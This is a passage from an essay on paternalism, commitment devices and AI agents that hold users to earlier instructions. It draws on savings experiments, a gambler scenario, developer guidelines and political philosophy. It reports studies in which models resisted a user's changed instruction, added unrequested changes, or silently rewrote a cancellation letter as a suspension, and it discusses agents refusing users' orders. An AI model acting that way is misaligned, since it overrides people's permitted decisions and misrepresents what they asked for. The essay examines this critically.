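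Participants worried mostly about how others would use a directive. A doctor might misjudge capacity, or follow old instructions without considering the present case. One professional imagined a relative producing the directive during a family quarrel and announcing that it was time to use it. Participants suggested that two psychiatrists assess capacity. Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages* summarises related research in three countries. It recommends that a neutral party attend the drafting, and that the patient, a relative and the doctor review afterwards whether the treatment was what the patient wanted.

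### When people choose the wrong contract

Healthy people also bind themselves, and field experiments have measured how well it works. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a Philippine bank that offered 710 current and former clients an account locked until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered Filipino smokers an account that returned their deposits after six months if they passed a urine test and gave the money to charity if they failed. John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, let low-income savers in the Philippines choose a plan of regular deposits and the penalty for abandoning it.

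| Contract | Accepted the offer | Average effect of offering it | Failed after accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account | 28% | Savings grew by 81 percentage points more than in the control group over a year | No penalty to incur |
| Smoking deposit | 11% | 3 percentage points more passed the test | About two-thirds |
| Regular deposits with a chosen penalty | 27% | A large rise in bank savings | 55% |

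The contracts helped on average, but most people who signed the two that carried penalties lost money. John suggests that many savers chose penalties too small to overcome their lack of self-control, and so paid them without benefiting. Those most aware of their own weakness tended to avoid the product. People can therefore misjudge themselves when they sign, as well as later when they want to be released. An agent that faithfully enforces such a contract may only penalize someone for misjudging what would work.

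### Software with an easy way out

Digital self-control tools have to strike a similar balance. Apple's Screen Time lets users dismiss a time limit with a tap, while the program Freedom blocks websites with no override. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reviews research suggesting that stricter tools reduce use more but also frustrate people into abandoning them. Users of one tool, HabitLab, tended to start with difficult restrictions and gradually move to easier ones.

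Lukoff and colleagues tested a much looser commitment on 46 Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube. Each participant used three versions of a video app for a week each. Explore opened with recommendations and played videos automatically. Focus opened with a search bar, hid recommendations by default and did not autoplay. Switch let people move freely between the two.

Participants rated Switch highest for sense of control, satisfaction and fit with their goals. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for control was 5.4 for Switch, 5 for Focus and 4.1 for Explore. The difference between Switch and Focus was statistically significant only for satisfaction. People often searched in Focus, then turned on Explore to see related videos. Focus did not reduce viewing, since people spent a median of 145 minutes a week in it, compared with 117 in Explore and 107 in Switch.

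The result is less clear than it looks because everyone used Switch last, after a week's practice with each of the other versions, and because the researchers made Explore more distracting by adding the word "viral" to every search. Switch also hardly binds users, since they can leave Focus freely. It probably works by keeping temptation off the first screen, which may be enough for someone who wants to learn to fix a tyre but not for someone already desperate to place a bet.

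Lukoff and colleagues also describe a possible next step in which the app, instead of the user, would switch modes and so decide when the restriction applies. A search for "flat tire" would keep the user in Focus, and a search for "standup comedy" would turn on Explore.

### Three powers of an AI enforcer

An AI agent that holds someone to an earlier instruction may have the power to interpret the terms, decide that the trigger has occurred, and refuse to release the person from the instruction. In Gergel and Owen's model, several people share these tasks under a court's supervision. A personal agent could do all three in a second without anyone checking its decisions.

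Even a short instruction needs interpreting. The saver's March rule covers large transfers after midnight, but tonight's order may not count as a "transfer", because the money might never leave the brokerage. The agent could reason that the saver would have wanted the rule to cover the order, but that would rely on hypothetical consent. When a term is unclear, the agent should therefore choose the narrower reading or, better, ask about such cases when the saver creates the rule.

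How much judgement the agent needs to apply the trigger depends on how the person words it. Any computer can check whether it is past midnight. If the saver had written "when I'm not thinking straight", the agent would have to infer a state of mind from messages, which is error-prone. A list of warning signs would be easier to apply, but an agent that blocked the order as soon as two signs appeared would repeat the mistake of the old Dutch directive.

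Careful drafting cannot solve the problem of release in the same way. Suppose the rule clearly covers the order, it is after midnight, and the saver says the rule no longer applies. If the agent ignores this, it may override a voluntary change of mind. If it considers whether the saver is thinking clearly or has a good enough reason, it is again making a judgement the contract seemed to make unnecessary, about whether the choice is voluntary or, worse, whether it is wise.

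The saver can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what will end the restriction. The Philippine savings account allowed early withdrawal in a few emergencies, with proof such as a hospital bill. An AI agent can check a document or count seven days without assessing anyone's state of mind. But no list of conditions covers everything, and the hardest requests for release will be those nobody foresaw.

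### A gambler with a new reason

In January, a man who has lost $14,000 on sports betting tells his AI agent to block all deposits to betting sites for a year, whatever he says later. In May, he asks it to let $50 through. His colleagues are holding a charity poker night on one of the sites, and he would rather not explain why he can't join them. The invitation is genuine, and the money will go to a hospice.

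He probably did not think of this case in January. It would be easy to confirm that the poker night is real, but that would not show whether he wants to spend an evening with colleagues or has been waiting for an excuse to open an account. The possible designs differ in who has to deal with this uncertainty.

| Design | What happens to the $50 | What the agent must judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
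| Fixed block for a year | The agent blocks it | Whether the payment is a deposit to a betting site | It blocks settled changes of mind as well as lapses |
| Seven-day delay | He can pay it next Friday if he still wants to | The same | The poker night will be over, and an urge may outlast the week |
| Named person who can release him | His brother decides | The same | His brother may be unreachable, resentful or easily persuaded |
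| AI discretion | The agent decides | Whether the reason is good and whether it is what moves him | He can keep trying new reasons |

AI discretion looks the most humane, since only the agent could hear about the hospice and make an exception right away. But the man can also argue with the agent. Suppose each bad excuse has an independent 5% chance of convincing it. If he tries 20 excuses in an evening, the chance that at least one will work is about 64%. The agent could avoid this by distrusting every reason, but then it would work like a fixed block while appearing to consider what he says.

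The man cannot argue his way out of a fixed block, but the burden on him here is small. The block covers one kind of payment and ends in January. Only money is at stake, so Sun's argument from bodily integrity does not apply. If the agent merely refuses to make the deposit, he can still use another card. But if he has calmly decided that he can now play poker with friends, the block holds him to a decision he no longer endorses. On Dougherty's view, keeping the block would then be hard paternalism.

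The delay avoids this because he gets what he wants if he keeps wanting it for a week. Nobody has to decide whether his reason is good. Most chances to bet come up again, so waiting a week usually does little harm, although he would miss the poker night. Unless unused releases expire, he could also request a release on a calm day and save it for a bad day.

His brother can consider things a timer can't, such as whether the colleagues also bet on football. But involving him carries the dangers that worried the German participants, and he may be the person the man least wants to tell. Gergel and Owen oppose giving relatives a formal role in enforcing a psychiatric directive, partly because of the strain on the relationship. A brother who can only release the man is less dangerous than one who can order a hospital admission, but he might still refuse out of spite.

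The best arrangement is probably a seven-day delay that the brother can cut short. The brother could approve the $50 tonight, but could not make the man wait more than a week. The agent would do little more than recognise a betting site and count the days. This would protect the man less than a fixed block if his urges last longer than a week, so the agent should explain the difference in January and let him choose. In May, it has no authority to use discretion he did not give it.

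### A stored preference is not a commitment

So far, the man has given his agent an explicit rule. Many agents also remember what users say and use it to infer what those users want. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied what happens when these inferences conflict with a new instruction. In one experiment, six models each spent ten rounds discussing a simulated executive's decision to remove a senior employee. The executive then reversed the decision and asked for an email or announcement to carry out the new one.

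The models produced a usable message in 197 of 270 runs, and in 71 of those they made changes nobody had requested, such as adding an apology. GPT-5.5 produced a usable message in all 45 of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of 45 and usually asked for an explanation instead. When five of the models received similar requests without the earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times. The executive had never asked the models to enforce an earlier view. They had helped form that view during the conversation, and some then treated it as grounds for resisting a change.

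An altered message can be more troubling than an open refusal. In another of Yang's experiments, participants asked a scripted assistant for a letter cancelling an investment. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 sent it. Eleven of those 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they now preferred suspension, but Yang could not tell whether they had changed their minds before or after sending the letter. On average, participants did not think this assistant questioned their decision any more than one that had complied.

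The gambler could have said three things in January. "I want to stop gambling" expresses a preference, which the agent may mention if he later tries to bet. "Block my deposits" is an instruction, but a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one. Only "block my deposits even if I ask you not to" gives the agent a commitment to enforce. The agent cannot infer that commitment from his past behaviour, because even ten years of regretting every bet would show only that he might welcome a block.

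In a less clear case that Yang describes, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. Yang counts the refusal as authorised because the programmer had set the rule himself. But unless he had also said that the rule should survive a later request, it was an ordinary instruction, and his delight afterwards did not authorise the refusal. The assistant could have reminded him of the rule and asked whether he still wanted it.

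An agent can prevent most of this confusion when someone first proposes a rule. It should ask whether the rule should still apply if the person later asks to break it. It should then save the person's exact words where they can see them, along with an end date and a way to cancel the rule. If it has no such record, it should treat what it remembers as a preference, mention it once, and do what the person asks now.

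## Who is entitled to intervene

Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, imagines Fatima, a ten-year-old who wants to hear a very loud band without earplugs. Her father refuses to let her go because he is worried about her hearing, and that seems acceptable. But if a neighbour locked her in the house for the same reason, her father could fairly object. Fatima's age means that someone may decide for her, but it does not give everyone the authority to do so.

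An agent could be in the neighbour's position even if it correctly judges that the saver's order is nonvoluntary. Anyone may seize the man at Mill's unsafe bridge, partly because there is no time to find someone with a better claim to decide. The agent usually has time to ask the saver or a person the saver has named. If the order is voluntary, the agent has an even weaker claim to intervene, because the saver, who has the best claim to decide, has already decided.

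### Putting one's own judgement in place of another's

Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires interference with liberty or autonomy. In 2000 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin proposed a different one, which Groll quotes. On her account, A acts paternalistically towards B if A's behaviour, whether an act or an omission:

1. aims to affect B or the area of life that is properly B's to control;
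2. substitutes A's judgement or agency for B's;
3. concerns B's own interests or other matters legitimately under B's control; and
4. rests on A's belief that A's judgement or agency in these matters is, or is likely to be, in some way better than B's.

Unlike most other writers, Shiffrin does not require A to be acting for B's good for the act to count as paternalistic. She also thinks A can act paternalistically while staying within A's own rights, if A's motive is disrespect for B's ability to run B's life.

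Jonathan Quong also explains the wrong of paternalism by how the paternalist regards the other person, but he requires only a negative judgement about that person's abilities, not a comparison with the paternalist's own. A smoker who hides a friend's cigarettes, for example, may think that the friend lacks willpower without thinking that he has any more himself.

In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) builds on both accounts to explain why some paternalistic acts are worse than others. He divides practical reasoning into three powers and illustrates them with a recovered alcoholic who deceives her adult child to keep him from drinking. The saver's agent could do something similar at each stage.

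| Power | What the parent does | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition: seeing an option as worth considering | Keeps him from learning that alcohol has any appeal | Leaves the drug company out of every list and news summary |
| Discrimination: choosing among the options | Exaggerates the dangers of drinking | Overstates the odds of a failed trial |
| Satisfaction: carrying out the choice | Hides a drinking companion's invitation after he has decided not to drink | Hides a trading offer from a saver who has decided to stop betting |

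Cholbi thinks interfering with recognition is the most objectionable, because it determines what the person can then choose and do. It also shows the most mistrust, since the parent will not even risk letting her son think about drinking. Interfering with satisfaction is the least objectionable, because the parent accepts her son's goal and doubts only that he will stick to it. A benefit may therefore be large enough to justify hiding the invitation but not the censorship. A conscientious paternalist should interfere with the least fundamental power that will achieve their aim.

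The ranking is useful for AI because leaving an option off a list can be more serious than it looks. But it doesn't fit well when an agent refuses to carry out the saver's order. Cholbi counts tying a woman to a chair so that she can't eat a dessert as interference with satisfaction, and blocking the order seems to belong in the same category. He treats that kind of interference as mild because the person intervening shares the other's goal, but the agent does not share the saver's goal. Cholbi allows that force can make an act worse overall, but an agent that blocks an order because it thinks the bet is foolish shows more mistrust than his ranking suggests, even if it uses no force.

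A defender of the agent might say that its mistrust is justified. If ten years of records show that the saver loses nearly every bet, it seems dishonest to pretend otherwise. Cholbi answers that respecting people includes deferring to them on matters that belong to them, even when they reason imperfectly. The agent can therefore say that the bet is bad and still leave the decision to the saver.

Giving someone reasons usually avoids paternalism, because it lets them judge the reasons for themselves. Cholbi adds, following George Tsai, that reasons can be given disrespectfully, such as by overwhelming a person with them while pressing for a quick answer. An AI agent could easily do this to the saver at half past one, because it can produce forty objections in a few seconds.

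### Authority that comes from a relationship

Groll proposes that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good, unless they authorise somebody else. Groll thinks that people usually have implicit permission for ordinary kindnesses such as birthday presents, so the right does not usually forbid them. Romantic partners give each other wide permission of this kind. Students give a professor narrower permission, which covers making them hand in drafts for their own benefit but presumably not choosing their friends for them.

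On this view, an agent's authority depends on what the user took it on to do. Someone who signs up for a budgeting coach has plausibly authorised reminders about overspending. Someone who connects an agent to a brokerage account to place orders has authorised much less intervention. Even a general sign-up doesn't authorise every intervention. Kühler compares signing up to letting a friend influence your daily decisions. You could still object if the friend deliberately hid a good option because he thought it would be bad for you.

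An agent violates the right Groll proposes if it holds the saver's order purely out of concern for the saver, but not if it holds the order mainly because the company fears a lawsuit. This is odd, because many savers would mind the second more. Groll could reply that the second agent violates other rights, such as the saver's right to use their own money, and that his proposal explains only what is wrong with paternalism. He also does not claim that the right is absolute, so hard paternalism could still be justified if enough were at stake.

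### Whether software can distrust anyone

If paternalism insults people, it is unclear who insults the saver when an agent holds back their order. A turnstile that rejects a valid ticket annoys the passenger but does not think less of them. One might conclude that only the developer can be paternalistic, and that the agent is just the developer's instrument.

That description fits a simple rule well. If engineers program an agent to hold every large order after midnight, they have made a judgement about customers in general, and the agent applies it. The description fits less well when a model reads nine agitated messages and concludes on its own that this saver should wait. Nobody at the company has heard of the saver or formed an opinion of the saver's judgement.

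Kühler argues that when a health app analyses a user's data and chooses how to influence the user, the paternalising party is the AI system itself. He adapts Dworkin's definition of paternalism to fit such apps. Although an app has no intentions and no idea of what is good for anyone, it pursues a goal, and it behaves as if it had such an idea because its programmers have given it a measurable target for health. It can influence decisions, for instance by leaving certain foods out of its recipes, and users who do not know about these omissions cannot have consented to them.

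A reviewer suggested to Kühler that the real paternalist might be a health insurer that makes its customers use the app. He replied with the example of parents who tell an older child to watch a younger one. The parents may be ultimately responsible, but the older child also acts paternalistically when deciding that the younger one may not climb a tree.

The comparison supports Kühler's claim about who interferes, but the older child, unlike the agent, can be sorry and can learn to answer for what he did. Kühler says that health apps cannot justify their notion of health because they are not persons who can take part in a debate about reasons. Current language models can argue about health at length, but only the company can pay compensation or change the product. It may therefore be the agent that interferes and the company that must answer for it.

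Cholbi's account makes the puzzle about insults less important. He holds that paternalism insults people because it intrudes on their agency, so the intrusion is the more basic wrong. He also distinguishes the mistrust an act shows from the mistrust the actor feels, and compares paternalism to cruelty, which can be unintentional. On this view, the saver can complain that another's judgement has replaced their own, even if neither the agent nor anyone at the company feels contempt.

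### Declining to help

In another of Groll's cases, Fatima is an adult whose doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing. She can get to a concert only in her friend Rob's car, and he hides his keys for her own good. Groll contrasts this with a version in which Rob hides the keys to Fatima's car. That plainly violates her property rights, but she has no right to use Rob's car.

On a definition based on liberty, Rob is not being paternalistic when he keeps his own keys, because he takes away nothing Fatima was entitled to. Groll thinks Feinberg would probably have said this. On Shiffrin's definition, which covers omissions, Rob is paternalistic if he has substituted his judgement about Fatima's hearing for hers. But if he mainly wants to avoid being involved in her injury, he is making a decision about his own conduct, and the refusal may not be paternalistic.

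An assistant that is one of many is like Rob with his own car. Suppose the saver can open the brokerage's app and place the order in two minutes. If the agent says at once that it won't place the order, the saver loses some convenience but can still make the decision. The saver may still resent being treated as incompetent, and on Shiffrin's account that resentment can be justified.

An agent that controls the saver's accounts is like Rob with Fatima's keys. If the brokerage accepts instructions only from the agent, or only the agent has the password, the agent's refusal to place an order keeps the saver from their own money, and calling this "declining to help" would be misleading. Unlike Rob, the agent can decline to place the order and immediately give the saver direct access to the account.

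| What the agent does | On a liberty-based definition | On Shiffrin's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Declines openly because it thinks the bet unwise, and the saver can easily use another route | Not paternalistic | Paternalistic |
| Declines openly because its company does not want to take part in such bets, and the saver can easily use another route | Not paternalistic | Probably not paternalistic |
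| Declines because it thinks the bet unwise, and keeps sole control of the account | Paternalistic | Paternalistic |
| Declines because it thinks the bet unwise, but returns control in time for the saver to act | Not paternalistic | Paternalistic, though the saver can still make the trade |

The two definitions therefore disagree about whether a refusal is disrespectful, but they agree that an agent must not use its control of an account to stop the user from doing what it refused to do. Real products fall at different points between the two assistants. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, introduces ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a personal agent pay for things with a saved card. The user reviews the seller, items and total, then authorises each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. If the agent refused to buy something, the user could still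 buy it directly with the same card.

Having other assistants to turn to helps only if they behave differently. If ten brokerages offer agents that run on the same model, and that model declines large bets at night, all ten agents will refuse the saver's bet. An ordinary order form that no AI supervises would help the saver more than another such agent.

### The case for letting an AI steer

So far, AI has appeared mainly as a threat to the user's authority, but Sunstein (2024) argues in *Brave New World?* that it could greatly improve people's lives while leaving them free to choose. He proposes "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers overcome a lack of information and predictable errors of judgement. These errors create what economists call internalities, the harms people do to their future selves.

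Suppose one refrigerator costs $600 and uses $110 of electricity a year, while another costs $750 and uses $60. Over ten years, the first costs $1,700 in total and the second $1,350, so a shopper who looks only at the price tag loses $350. A choice engine could show both totals and recommend the second refrigerator, and a shopper who is moving abroad in a year could still buy the first. The engine can thus correct a likely mistake without anyone having to determine whether a particular shopper is making it.

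Sunstein wants people to have a high degree of freedom of choice because they care about different things. He warns that choice engines may have their own biases, including some that humans do not share, and that self-interested companies could use the engines to exploit consumers. He thinks legal safeguards are needed against deception and manipulation. He also allows that choice engines might nudge or even require consumers to take account of costs to other people.

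For most purchases this is a strong case, and an agent that told the saver the odds of a failed trial would be doing something similar. But a choice engine must leave things out. If it shows five refrigerators out of two hundred, it affects the shopper's power to consider options, which Cholbi thinks most deserves protection. Shoppers need a filter, and one that follows their own criteria simply helps them. A filter that silently removed every option it classed as unwise would still be "soft" in Sunstein's sense, because shoppers could in principle look elsewhere, but they would have no reason to.

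Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay on a newer paper by Sunstein, suggests that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. An AI that knows better than the individual weakens Mill's argument that people should decide for themselves because they know their own circumstances best. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies only on that argument, but better predictions don't affect Feinberg's argument from sovereignty.

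If someone must judge whether a person is fit to decide, an AI might also make a better guardian than many humans. A son who stops his mother from spending her savings may be thinking of his inheritance, and a tired doctor may take the easiest course. An AI will not inherit anything or get tired. It can apply the same standard to rich and poor customers, and keep a record that an outsider can check.

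Even if an AI agent has no interests of its own, its company does. A firm that charges 0.5% a year to manage the saver's $60,000 earns $300 a year while the money stays there, so it profits if its agent discourages large withdrawals. A firm that earns a commission on each trade has the opposite incentive. Consistency is also valuable only if the standard is sound, because a harsh rule in a popular model affects everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients. Even an impartial expert needs some authority to act, which is why a neighbour may not take over the saver's money even if they would manage it brilliantly.

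### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to respect users' decisions about their own lives and to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". It describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and it says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. This last point matters because a developer that counted only the harm its model causes by helping would have a strong reason to make it refuse.

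The constitution still gives Claude some room to act on its own view of what a user needs. Claude should not encourage people to depend on it unless they would endorse this on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, unlike someone who has said they want to improve. Endorsement on reflection is a form of hypothetical consent, so the standard is safest when Claude uses it to restrain itself. Using it to refuse code to someone who insists on having it would be much riskier.

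OpenAI describes a similar tension between empowering users and preventing harm. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version of its guidelines for models, says that they should help users make "their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. The October version, *Model Spec* (2025), acknowledges that harmful instructions put the two goals in direct conflict. Its examples are instructions for self-harm and advice that helps someone carry out a violent act. It says the model should follow instructions unless they belong to specific categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", which means helping only as far as is safe. The February version used "extra caution" instead of "safe completion".

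Users can predict a model's refusals more easily from defined categories than from a general instruction to care about their flourishing, but the categories may cover a harmless request or miss a dangerous one. For a question about self-harm, it is reasonable to accept some unpredictability for better judgement. Predictability matters more for an agent with access to someone's savings, because the person needs to know in advance whether it will carry out their orders.

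OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that clear public guidelines matter for fairness because people need to understand, and be able to question, how and why an AI treats them as it does. A saver whose order is held could at least check whether the published rules allow the hold. But publishing a rule does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic says that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution.

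### Power that happens to be used kindly

Suppose the saver's agent has sole control of the account and has placed every order the saver requested for three years. On a liberty-based view, there is nothing to object to, because nobody has interfered with the saver. Republican political philosophers, of whom Philip Pettit is the best known, disagree because they hold that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it does. For example, a slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master lets him.

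The saver's position is similar in that the company can change the agent's instructions overnight, and the saver will find out when an order fails to go through. Developers do revise these instructions. Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records an August update to the Model Spec that, among other things, clarified how its models should relate to teenagers. These revisions may well be improvements, but users did not make them and cannot veto them.

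Critics such as Matthew Kramer reply that power matters only to the extent that it makes interference likely. Almost anyone could lock a neighbour in a shed, but we do not usually think that this power makes the neighbour unfree. This is a fair reply to the claim that all unused power is a wrong. But the law punishes people who lock up their neighbours, whereas a company may face no penalty for holding a customer's order if its terms of service allow it. Winning a complaint later also does little for the customer if the trade has lost its value by morning.

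The objection is therefore strongest against agents that people cannot easily overrule or leave. It has little force against the Robinhood arrangement, in which the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. It also leaves room for some restrictions. In Pettit's example, a drinker gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. The friend interferes by keeping the key overnight, but does not dominate the drinker, who set the terms and can end the arrangement. The gambler's seven-day delay is also interference without domination, for the same reason.

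*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly argues that users should be able to choose between a system that simply follows instructions and one that supports their long-term development. Such a choice would give an agent authority it otherwise lacks, provided the choice is real. If few users noticed the default, or if they could not switch off the supportive setting, the developer would still be making the decision.

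People's reactions to AI assistants fit this concern fairly well. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) studied how 305 participants responded to assistants with different levels of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, even though they did not always think such actions reduced their autonomy.

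"Soft" here seems to describe how far the assistant goes, as it does for Sunstein, not whether the person's choice was voluntary. The results therefore do not show that people accept Feinberg's theory. They do suggest that people can object to an assistant acting alone even when they do not feel restricted by it. Perhaps they think the decision was theirs to make, as Shiffrin and Groll would say, or dislike depending on the assistant's good behaviour. They may also expect it to make mistakes, in which case their resistance could fade as assistants become more reliable.
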